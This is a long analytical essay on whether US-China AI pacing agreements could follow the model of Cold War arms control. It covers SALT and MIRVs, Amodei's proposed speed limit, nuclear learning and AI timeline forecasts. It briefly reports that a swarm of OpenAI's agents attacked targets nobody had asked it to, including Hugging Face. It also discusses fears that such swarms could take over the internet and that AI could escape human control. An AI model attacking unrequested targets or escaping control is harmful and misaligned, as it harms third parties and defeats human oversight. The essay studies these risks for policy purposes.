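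Negotiators could lower the threshold on a schedule or limit the rate of progress. The more a limit accounts for better algorithms, the more inspectors have to see.

| Limit | What happens as algorithms improve | What inspectors would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold | Developers can build more capable models within it | How many chips each site has, and how long they work on one training run |
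| Threshold that falls on a schedule | The limit keeps its force if the schedule matches the real gain | The same at smaller and smaller sites, plus evidence of how efficient the latest methods are |
| Rate of progress | The limit keeps its force if both sides can measure progress | How developers use AI in their own research, and how capable each new model is |

The difficulty with a falling threshold is choosing the schedule. Suppose the two sides assume a gain of 3 times a year and cut the threshold to match. If the real gain is 6 times, then after thirty months a developer at the limit could build a system that they had expected to require nearly six times as much compute. If the real gain is only 1.8 times, the threshold will fall too far and cover ordinary commercial work, giving companies a reason to lobby against it. Even a perfect schedule would become harder to police, because many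 more sites can do a training run of 10²³ operations than one of 10²⁵. Reviews could correct the schedule, but only if neither side used them to reopen the whole bargain.

### Amodei's speed limit

A limit on the rate of progress would avoid the need to guess how fast algorithms will improve. The best-known version is in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published in September. It gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026 because it increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI, which Amodei calls recursive self-improvement. The second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the company Hugging Face. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

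He proposes three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, and Anthropic immediately committed to this. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of "unchecked" progress. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. With China, he suggests starting with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and then moving on to a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He thinks a full pause is unlikely because it would be so hard to verify.

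Amodei presents SALT as a model for the speed limit. In The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, public policy specialist Aditya Sinha objects that a satellite can count missiles but nothing can count a rate of self-improvement. From outside, he writes, a data centre training its own successor looks exactly like one answering questions about recipes. The history of MIRVs supports his objection, since the SALT negotiators limited what satellites could count but not the number of warheads inside each missile. Similarly, most of what a speed limit would cover takes place inside the data centre.

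The two sides would also have to agree on what they were measuring. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term recursive self-improvement for a full intelligence recursion, and adds that "we are not there yet". Amodei uses it for something that has already begun. A limit on recursive self-improvement would restrict every leading developer today under Amodei's definition, but nobody yet under the first. Measuring progress by test results is also a problem. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers pacing to a pause.

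In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included speed limits among five principles for American legislation. A speed limit could, for example, require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build more advanced ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which Amodei says the company may lengthen.

A waiting period is easier to check than a rate, because checking it takes only a date and a record of what the model did afterwards. It also becomes a stronger restraint as self-improvement speeds up, whereas a fixed compute threshold becomes weaker. If a developer takes six months to get from one model to the next, a wait of 14 days would add about 8 per cent to that time, and 60 to 90 days would add between a third and a half. If AI cut the six months to one, 14 days would add nearly half, and 60 to 90 days would make each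 step three to four times as long. These figures are the most a wait could add, since a developer could keep working with its older models during the wait.

But a waiting period limits how often developers can produce a new model, not how much each one improves. They could save up improvements and put more of them into each model, much as the superpowers put more warheads on each launcher. An agreement would also have to define a new model, which is difficult when a company can keep training an old one. Some AI safety experts quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) think Amodei's proposals would not stop the most dangerous advances.

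Inspectors would have to see a developer's internal records to check any of this. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Those evaluators are Americans whom the companies invited. American and Chinese companies would find it much harder to open their records to inspectors from the other country.

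### Whose stage would the limit stop?

A speed limit could also fail for the same reason the MIRV proposals failed in 1970, because it could lock in one side's lead. Amodei wants the United States to keep its controls on chip exports and widen its lead over China during the next three to five years, which he thinks would leave more room to negotiate limits later. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. To Beijing, an equal speed limit set while the United States was ahead would look much like the American proposal to ban MIRV tests after the United States had already run its own.

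Amodei's timing is hard to reconcile with his own warnings. If dangerous swarms are 6 to 12 months away, three to five years is a long time to spend improving a bargaining position. The United States led in MIRVs for about five years and did not use that lead to secure a limit on them.

AI may still be at a stage like the one before MIRV testing ended. AI models cannot yet build their successors without people, so many employees know how the research is going, and some want limits. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The institute recommends that Washington use its talks with Beijing to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying them. As AI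 takes over more of the research, fewer people will be able to tell an inspector what is happening.

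## How quickly did governments learn about nuclear danger, and are they learning faster about AI?

Before SALT I, leaders took years to change their minds on some questions, as Soviet leaders did about missile defence. Political scientists call such changes nuclear learning, though they disagree about how much of it took place. If governments must learn before they will accept limits, they cannot reach an agreement on AI until they have learned enough about it.

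### Simple and complex learning

In *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, the Harvard political scientist Joseph Nye (1987) distinguished simple from complex learning. In simple learning, a government uses new information to find better means to the same ends. For example, after watching the Soviet Union keep its rail-mobile SS-24 missiles in garrisons, the US Air Force decided that it might be safe enough to do the same with its own rail-mobile missiles. Its goal was still to have missiles that could survive an attack. In complex learning, a government sees that its goals conflict and changes or reorders them. A government that has sought superiority might conclude that it is safer if its rival can also retaliate.

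Nye found that the superpowers had learned to different degrees in five areas: how destructive nuclear weapons are, how to keep control of them, how to stop their spread, how to keep an arms race stable, and what military forces deterrence requires. He thought shared beliefs in these areas helped the superpowers agree on rules, which then led to more learning.

Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, distinguishes factual learning, which is about what the weapons do, from inferential learning, which is about what policy should follow. People who accept the same facts may infer that they must abolish nuclear weapons, that both sides need forces that give nobody a reason to strike first, or that superiority is worth having. Knopf argues that cooperation is more likely when leaders in rival countries draw the same inference.

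### How arms control reached the White House

A small group of Americans advocated the second of those inferences. Emanuel Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, calls them an epistemic community, meaning a network of experts who share beliefs about how something works and what governments should do about it. They were mostly physicists, economists and strategists, and many had worked at RAND or advised the government on weapons.

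The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin set out the group's case in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They argued that enemies share an interest in avoiding an unwanted war, limiting the damage if one starts, and spending less on preparing for it. Enemies can therefore cooperate on military matters, through informal understandings as well as treaties, without first becoming friends or disarming. Weapons that make a surprise attack tempting endanger both sides, so each gains if the other's retaliatory forces are safe. According to a passage that Adler quotes, most senior American officers found this odd, because it seemed to follow that the United States should not aim at Soviet missiles or defend its own cities.

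The ideas spread quickly among people who followed policy. *Arms Control* (1960), a special issue of the journal *Daedalus*, was meant as a handbook on the subject, and an enlarged edition sold out its first printing of 20,000 copies. In January 1961 Kennedy took office and made one of the group, Jerome Wiesner, his science adviser. Wiesner had run the staff of a 1957 government study of defence against nuclear attack, which convinced him that nothing could really protect the American people in a nuclear war. One historian, cited in Adler's notes, judged that the group invented modern arms-control theory between 1958 and 1960. By that dating, the theory reached the White House within about three years, though it might have taken longer if the close 1960 election had gone the other way.

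Persuading the Soviet Union took longer. When experts from both sides met in Geneva in 1958 to discuss monitoring a nuclear test ban, the Western scientists often expected to persuade the Eastern ones with logic. In the early 1960s, analysts at RAND still thought Soviet military planners had no interest in this technical approach to arms control.

### Four lessons and how long they took

The table shows the time from early evidence for each lesson, or a prominent early statement of it, to a policy that reflected it. Other starting dates are possible.

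| Lesson | Early evidence or statement | Policy | Time | What carried it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons need locks against unauthorised use | RAND study, October 1958 | Kennedy's order, June 1962 | 3 years 8 months | Analysts and an inspection by Congress |
| Fallout from tests harms people far away | American test in the Pacific, March 1954 | Partial test ban, August 1963 | 9 years 5 months | The test itself and public protest |
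| Missile defences can feed an arms race | Scientists' meeting in India, January 1964 | ABM Treaty, May 1972 | 8 years 4 months | Scientists' contacts and American officials |
| Nobody can win a nuclear war | Soviet premier's speech, March 1954 | Joint US-Soviet statement, November 1985 | 31 years 8 months | Exercises, internal debate and a change of leader |

Locks on nuclear weapons came fastest. The RAND study warned that someone might set off a weapon by accident or without permission. In late 1960, members of Congress toured NATO bases in Europe and found American bombs on allied aircraft with very few American guards. About eighteen months later, Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe. This was simple learning, because the United States had always wanted to control its own weapons. The locks also did not require Soviet consent, though American officials publicized them in the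 hope that the Soviet Union would copy them.

The US government needed outside pressure to act on the danger of nuclear fallout. President Dwight Eisenhower was open to arms control but preferred his own proposals, such as sharing civilian nuclear technology. Knopf found that protests in the United States and abroad made the Eisenhower administration prioritize a test ban. Protest had much less effect on the terms once serious negotiations began.

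Scientists did much to pass on the lesson about missile defence. At a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in early 1964, the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on how such defences affect the arms race. The Pugwash conferences had brought together scientists from both blocs since 1957. In November the Soviet Union paraded what appeared to be a missile defence system of its own. A smaller group of American and Soviet experts began meeting in 1965 and continued for ten years. Governments took nearly fifteen years to learn this lesson, counting from Wiesner's conclusion in 1957 rather than from the Udaipur paper.

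Soviet leaders heard the fourth lesson early, but the Soviets were still arguing about it more than a decade later. In March 1954 the premier, Georgi Malenkov, said publicly that another world war would mean the end of civilisation. His colleagues objected, and he soon retracted the statement. In 1965 a Soviet general, Talenskii, called it a dangerous illusion to think that thermonuclear war could serve politics. Nye quotes the reply of a lieutenant colonel, Rybkin, that giving up on victory would lead to "moral disarmament". Adler cites historians who date a change in Soviet military doctrine to between 1964 and 1966.

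Exercises made the danger harder to ignore. General Andrian Danilevich later told American interviewers that Brezhnev took part in a 1972 exercise where officers described the effects of an American first strike. When they asked him to press a button that would launch real missiles with dummy warheads, Brezhnev was visibly shaken and asked his defence minister whether it was definitely an exercise.

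The clearest Soviet case of complex learning came under Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985. That November, he and President Ronald Reagan declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". According to the encyclopedia article *Arms Control*, Gorbachev went further, saying that security between the two countries could only be mutual. He also stopped Soviet nuclear tests for about two years and let American scientists set up seismic equipment near Soviet test sites.

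Complex learning could also be quicker. In the early 1960s the United States was planning a shared NATO nuclear force, which the Soviet Union feared would bring West Germany closer to having the bomb. Between 1964 and 1966 the two governments worked out an understanding that denied West Germany its own nuclear weapons, which opened the way to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. To reach it, the United States had to put stopping the spread of nuclear weapons ahead of a plan for sharing them, a change that took about two years. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) counts the bargain among early cases in which both sides learned to cooperate by experimenting.

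### Learning or changed interests?

These dates do not prove that learning caused the policies. Jack Levy (1994), in *Learning and foreign policy*, distinguishes learning from structural adjustment, in which a government changes its policy because its circumstances have changed. To show that learning mattered, a historian must establish that leaders' beliefs changed and that the new beliefs changed the policy. Levy also warns that politicians can pick experts who already agree with them. Kennedy may have hired arms controllers because he already wanted arms control.

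Scholars of foreign policy also disagree about what "learning" means. Philip Tetlock counted five uses of the word in their studies, some of them incompatible. Levy counts false lessons as learning because they also change policy, while other writers use the word only when beliefs become more accurate.

The locks pass Levy's test best, because officials' information changed between 1958 and 1962 while American interests stayed nearly the same. Missile defence is harder to judge. Adler thinks American ideas shaped the ABM Treaty, but he also lists reasons besides parity for the Soviet leaders to sign. For example, the arrival of MIRVs or the hope of moving money to the civilian economy could have been enough to persuade them.

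Gorbachev's case supports the view that learning can change policy. The Soviet Union's circumstances were much the same before and after he took power in March 1985, but its policy soon changed a great deal. Bar Simon Tov argues more generally that leaders react differently to the same painful conflict because they hold different beliefs. Still, a leader's beliefs may not affect policy until acting on them is politically possible. Levy cites research suggesting that Yuri Andropov, an earlier Soviet leader, had already decided that Soviet troops needed to leave Afghanistan but thought withdrawal was politically impossible.

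Two governments also don't have to learn the same thing before they sign an agreement. *The Purposes of Arms Control* argues that successful agreements have often served several purposes at once. Washington and Beijing might need decades to reach a shared theory of AI danger, but they could agree much sooner on limits that each wanted for its own reasons.

### Lessons that did not last

The American commitment to limiting missile defence weakened well before the Cold War ended. In 1983, eleven years after the ABM Treaty, President Reagan announced a programme to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". President Clinton later tried to amend the treaty to allow defences against a small attack or an accidental launch. The negotiations failed, but according to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, they made it easier for President George W. Bush to withdraw, which ended the treaty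 in 2002.

It is debatable whether Americans had forgotten the lesson. Clinton and Bush were worried about North Korea, Iraq and Iran, whose small arsenals did not raise the problem McNamara had described to Kosygin. But Russia and China still had to consider what American defences might do to their missiles. The institutions that preserved the lesson were also disappearing. The United States closed its Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1999 and moved its work to the State Department.

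The locks on Minuteman missiles may have been less secure than they looked. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Air Force kept the codes set to a row of zeros until 1977, which the Air Force denies. A government can adopt a safety measure even when the people who operate the weapons haven't accepted the reason for it.

### What is different about AI?

Governments set up institutions for AI much faster than they did for nuclear weapons. The United States created its Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961, sixteen years after Hiroshima. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Scientists from China and Western countries began meeting that year in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, partly modelled on Pugwash. Evaluators also have new systems to test every few months.

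AI can also produce failures that people survive and study. Levy mentions a "strategy of small losses", in which an organisation deliberately learns from minor failures, and says that it suits managers better than statesmen facing threats to national security. The attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 came close to being such a loss. It did real harm, but people could learn from it without fighting a war.

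Much of the evidence about AI, however, belongs to companies. Nuclear secrets belonged to governments, so a president could ask his own laboratories what a bomb would do. But a president who wants to know how much of a company's research AI now does has to rely largely on that company, which may lose money if the answer alarms him, and a foreign government has even more trouble finding out.

The facts about AI are also in dispute. Experts disagree about whether systems could escape human control at all, as well as about what to do if they could. Both superpowers could measure a nuclear explosion, and they argued mostly about the inferences to draw from the facts, Knopf's second stage. A finding that a model cannot do something may be out of date a year later, whereas Wiesner's 1957 conclusion still held when Nixon went to Moscow in 1972.

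No AI disaster has yet affected public memory as Hiroshima did. *Learning, Realism, and Alliances* (Reiter, 1994) proposes that governments tend to learn only from events as large as a major war or a depression, and that they draw simple lessons about which policies work. Reiter tested the theory on the alliances of small powers, so it may not carry over to AI. The nuclear record fits it only partly. Hiroshima showed everyone that the bomb was terrible, but the superpowers still spent decades building more. The lessons about locks on weapons and missile defence came mainly from experts' studies and arguments. The lack of a comparable AI disaster therefore seems to hinder public pressure more than technical agreement.

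Heads of government were quick to accept one lesson from experts about AI, but they have been slower to put it into practice. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) describes a growing international consensus on this, but notes that governments have no agreed definitions or means of accountability. The nuclear powers have not held sustained talks on how each would apply the principle.

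### What Trump and Xi have said

Trump's public position on AI shifted within weeks. By mid-September 2026 he had rejected guardrails, saying the only one needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). On 29 September he signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

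At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen in November, Trump called AI almost entirely good but said it had some bad elements that people had to manage very carefully. He also said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation and anything else that could restrain the technology, Interfax-Ukraine reported. In China's record of his talks with Xi, Trump called for cooperation on superintelligence, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

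This is simple learning at most. Trump has accepted some new means, such as auditors and the incident channel with Beijing, but his aims are still American leadership and fast growth. It may not be learning at all, because by September the heads of leading AI companies were asking for some restraint, and a president who wanted to keep their support had reason to sound more careful whatever he believed. Complex learning would involve a change in those aims. Trump might say, for instance, that an American lead could itself be dangerous if it pushed China into taking risks, and accept some limit on that lead.

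Xi's language sounds closer to complex learning. In Shenzhen he said that the two countries should coordinate to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. In July he had called for shared rules and technical standards. But China had already called for human control in its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, so his recent statements don't show that his views have changed. He also gave up little by making them, because shared rules could restrain the United States more than China. Beijing has rejected a slowdown, which would have restrained its own developers.

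Public statements are weak evidence of what governments believe. Kosygin publicly supported missile defences while officials in Moscow privately argued about them. In the 1950s, according to a writer whom Adler quotes, American leaders were "pretending to work for disarmament" that they did not want. Actions that require a sacrifice are more convincing, as when Gorbachev let American seismologists into the Soviet Union. For AI, a comparable step would be to let the other country's experts test an advanced model before release, or to delay a valuable model because of a danger that the other side had found.

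If governments also need new leaders to learn the larger lessons about AI, there is little time. The next American president takes office in January 2029, two months before negotiators who started in September 2026 and worked at SALT's pace would be ready to sign. A new administration might understand the danger better, but like Nixon's it would need time to prepare.

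## How much time do forecasts of AI progress leave?

If the United States and China opened talks in December 2026 and moved at the pace of the SALT talks, they would sign an agreement in June 2029. They would need to sign before whichever AI development would make the agreement useless, and forecasters disagree about what that development is and when it will arrive. Some expect AI to take over AI research during 2027, while others do not expect AI to match top professionals in every desk job until about 2050.

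### Which event ends the time for negotiation?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, tracks a series of AI milestones. One is an automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), defines a later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, roughly as the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Superintelligence would come later still.

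The arrival of an automated coder seems too early a deadline for an agreement, because people would still decide which experiments to run and a government could ask them what was happening. Superintelligence is too late, because by then a state would either have little need for an agreement or have lost the control it needed to carry one out.

The start of an intelligence recursion is a better choice. Before then, a government that accepts a limit only has to promise not to start one. Afterwards, the leading government would have to give up something it already has, as the United States would have had to do with MIRVs after 1970. Its lead might also be growing every week, which would give it less reason to sign and its rival more reason to attack.

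A forecast of when general AI will arrive can be a poor guide to when a recursion will start. To count as general AI in one question on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events, a system must be able to assemble a model car, among other things. An AI that failed this test might still be able to design its own successor.

No forecast covered here gives a date for the recursion, so the superhuman AI researcher is the nearest substitute. A company that had one could start a recursion, though it could also choose to keep people in charge. The start of a recursion may be hard to see. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI research could speed up substantially before it was fully automated. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists several events that a timeline could predict, including the point after which human decisions can no longer change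 the outcome. He expects people to lose that ability gradually and doubts that recursive self-improvement has a single starting moment, but he still finds it useful to speak of a point where it has clearly begun.

### From one year to twenty-four

Several forecasts come with large qualifications. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and reports "strong progress", according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* But Altman has called the date an internal goal that the company might completely fail to meet, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). The Institute for Progress (IFP) study of automated research cites a simple METR model that extends current trends.

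The longest forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The institute surveyed AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction. Its demanding definition of general AI requires the AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date and conditions | Months from December 2026 |
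|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027, if developers do not deliberately slow down much | 1 to 12 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 per cent chance before 2028, on the same condition | Up to 12 |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028, a company target | 15 |
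| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI that passes a set of tests | August 2028 | 20 |
| METR's simple model | AI does over 99 per cent of AI research tasks | By 2032, if trends continue | About 60 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI that passes harder tests, including the model car | October 2032 | 70 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | General AI by the institute's definition | Median 2047, if it arrives before 2100 | About 245 |
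| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | General AI by the institute's definition | Median 2050, if it arrives before 2100 | About 280 |

Different definitions explain part of the gap between 2027 and 2050, since an AI could transform AI research before it could do every office job well, but they are unlikely to explain all 23 years. The institute also questioned its experts in April and May, months before the evidence that persuaded Lifland and his colleagues to move their dates.

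These forecasts leave negotiators very different amounts of time. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives at the end of 2027, talks that open now will have run for a year. After a year of SALT, the delegations were three months into a stalemate. They were still in it at fifteen months, the point that talks opening now would reach by OpenAI's target date. If METR's simple model is right, there would be time to negotiate SALT twice. Anthropic takes the pessimistic view. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) quotes the company's remark that earlier verification regimes took decades to build and "We don't have that long."

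### The evidence for 2027

METR's time horizon, one of the best-known measures of AI progress, is the length of task at which a model fails half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people, and most of the tasks are in software. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By March 2026, it was at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos.

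METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. After METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, growth looked closer to tenfold a year, according to the blog post *METR Time Horizons*. Anthropic gives a doubling time of about four months. A model that starts at 16 hours in March 2026 would reach a month of human work, or about 167 hours, by around May 2027 if the horizon doubles every four months, and by around March 2028 if it doubles every seven. A September paper by more than 20 researchers tentatively suggests that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026).

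These extrapolations have two weaknesses. METR considers time-horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it cannot easily tell whether the trend is continuing. It is also unclear how long a horizon an automated coder would need, and the AI Futures Project notes that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough.

In August, the group therefore gave more weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Its simplest model assumes that the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at a steady rate. If the uplift today is *u*, the uplift an automated coder would provide is *U*, and the doubling time is *d*, then the time left is *d* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)). Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 today, 20 for an automated coder and a doubling time of five months, which give about 21 months, or May 2028. But he thought today's uplift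 could be as low as 1.04. That small change in the estimate of present uplift lengthens the time left to about 44 months and moves the date to spring 2030, about two years later.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, changed the forecasters' minds. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It found that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before on an index that combines many tests (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up.

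Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, since 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of so large an effect by November. They then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

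- Their full model, restricted to simulations that matched METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027.
- A straight-line projection of AI's "research taste", its ability to choose experiments worth running, gave July or September 2027.
- The share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI had automated pointed to late 2027.
- Anthropic employees' own reports of how much AI sped up their work pointed to mid-2028.

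The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods use data from one company. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them because the details might help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reported that when METR varied its assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the estimates ranged from 1.1 times the earlier rate, which would be almost no speed-up, to 2.9 times.

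### Reasons to expect a longer wait

Benchmarks favour tasks with clear answers, because a computer can mark them, but real research is messier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares the forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At OpenAI, the length of the real tasks that AI could complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* would predict. Anthropic has not published comparable figures, so Naam uses little or no data from it, and his evidence is strongest for companies that METR did not investigate.

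IFP notes that, as of August 2026, Epoch AI's outside measurements showed no recent speed-up in AI capabilities. One explanation is that Anthropic's acceleration appears mostly in models it has not released. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. A foreign government that relied on public models could reach the same conclusion.

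Measurements of how much AI helps researchers can be too high or too low. In one METR study, 30 to 50 per cent of developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, so METR (2026) concluded that its estimate of AI's benefit was probably too low. Surveys of AI companies' employees may overstate the benefit. METR found that one such survey, by Anthropic, provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

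Progress could also slow if developers cannot keep adding compute and research staff as quickly. Training compute can keep growing at its recent rate only if developers spend ever more on chips, data centres and power. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, expected the growth of both compute and research staff to slow. *METR Time Horizons* expected slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable share of compute spending. METR's November findings suggest that this had not yet slowed Anthropic's progress.

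The forecasters' repeated revisions are another reason for caution. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, depicted AI taking over coding and then research during 2027. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In January 2026, HotNews.ro reported that the group had moved its forecast for superintelligence to 2034. By April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, the group returned to forecasting a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

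The forecasters deserve credit for revising their estimates in public, but a negotiation as long as SALT would outlast several such revisions. Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He argues that a plan is inadequate if it needs longer than that to work, or if it has no fallback should AI take longer. This seems the sensible way to use the forecasts. An even chance of such a system arriving within a year would be alarming, but governments would still need a policy for the following years in case it did not arrive.

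### When does progress feed on itself?

The forecasts also depend on how much AI speeds up its own development. Better AI does more or better research, which produces better algorithms and training methods. Developers use these to train a still better AI, and the cycle repeats. But the easiest discoveries tend to come first, so each further gain takes more research. Experiments also need compute, and better AI cannot quickly supply more of it because chip factories and data centres take a long time to build.

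*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) sums up this balance in a number, *R*, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress becomes harder. Progress amplifies itself when *R* is greater than 1. Suppose researchers find an improvement worth 10 points on a capability index. If *R* is 0.5, it leads to another 5 points in the next development cycle, then 2.5, and so on, for a total of 20. If *R* is 1.2, it leads to 12 points in the next cycle, then 14.4, and the gains keep growing.

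Crossing that threshold would not necessarily make takeoff fast. If *R* is 1.2, the gain in each cycle takes nearly four cycles to double, which is about two years with six-month cycles and about four months with one-month cycles. Fast progress also does not prove that developers have crossed the threshold, because feedback doubles the total effect of each improvement even when *R* is 0.5. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled is therefore compatible with a feedback loop that would never run away. The model also implies that *R* could pass 1 before anyone saw progress accelerate.

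In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) divide the feedback loop between AI and AI research into steps. For each step, they use an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent. If AI that is 1 per cent better yields 0.8 per cent more research, and 1 per cent more research yields AI that is 0.9 per cent better, then a 1 per cent improvement in AI leads to a further improvement of 0.72 per cent after one pass through the loop. One weak step can hold back the whole loop. Their rough calculation in September suggested that the actual loops were not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though they seemed to be getting stronger. They also warn that AI could become better at benchmarks of AI research without improving as much at other valuable work.

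Evidence from Anthropic gives some idea of how much weaker a feedback loop can be than individual productivity gains suggest. Employees using its best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI has sped up overall progress only 1.7 times. Some of the difference may be exaggeration, and some probably arises because a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast still has to wait for compute to run the experiment.

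Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organisation Forethought asked in 2025 how far software improvements could go once AI had fully automated AI research. In their model, progress accelerates without additional chips if each doubling of total research effort more than doubles software efficiency. They estimated about a 60 per cent chance that this would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. According to Lifland and colleagues, a simpler model by Davidson gives superintelligence in about a year if software alone can sustain the acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reaches a similar date by a naive extrapolation that assumes the acceleration METR found will compound.

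That assumption is the main point in dispute. The AI Futures Project made very fast takeoffs less likely in its August model by including the time needed to train a new AI before its developer can benefit from better algorithms. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, also gave a quarter of his simulated takeoffs a minimum length of six months, in case the model omits unavoidable research delays. IFP goes further and says full automation might only sustain the current rate of progress. By contrast, METR reported seeing no evidence of significant bottlenecks at Anthropic, though Anthropic redacted its analysis of them.

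### Preparation time and reaction time

The start of a recursion divides the time available into preparation time before it and reaction time after it. Reaction time ends when a limit would no longer work, which for simplicity can be taken as the arrival of superintelligence. The dates below are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Course of events | Recursion starts | Takeoff lasts | Preparation time | Reaction time |
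|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late and fast | December 2034 | 2 months | 96 months | 2 months |
| Early and slow | June 2027 | 4 years | 6 months | 48 months |
| Early and fast | June 2027 | 2 months | 6 months | 2 months |

With a late, fast takeoff, governments would have time for three negotiations as long as SALT, but they would have to finish before the danger was obvious. If they waited until a recursion alarmed them, they would have two months. Experts would have to persuade them to act in advance, as RAND's analysts helped persuade the US government to put locks on nuclear weapons.

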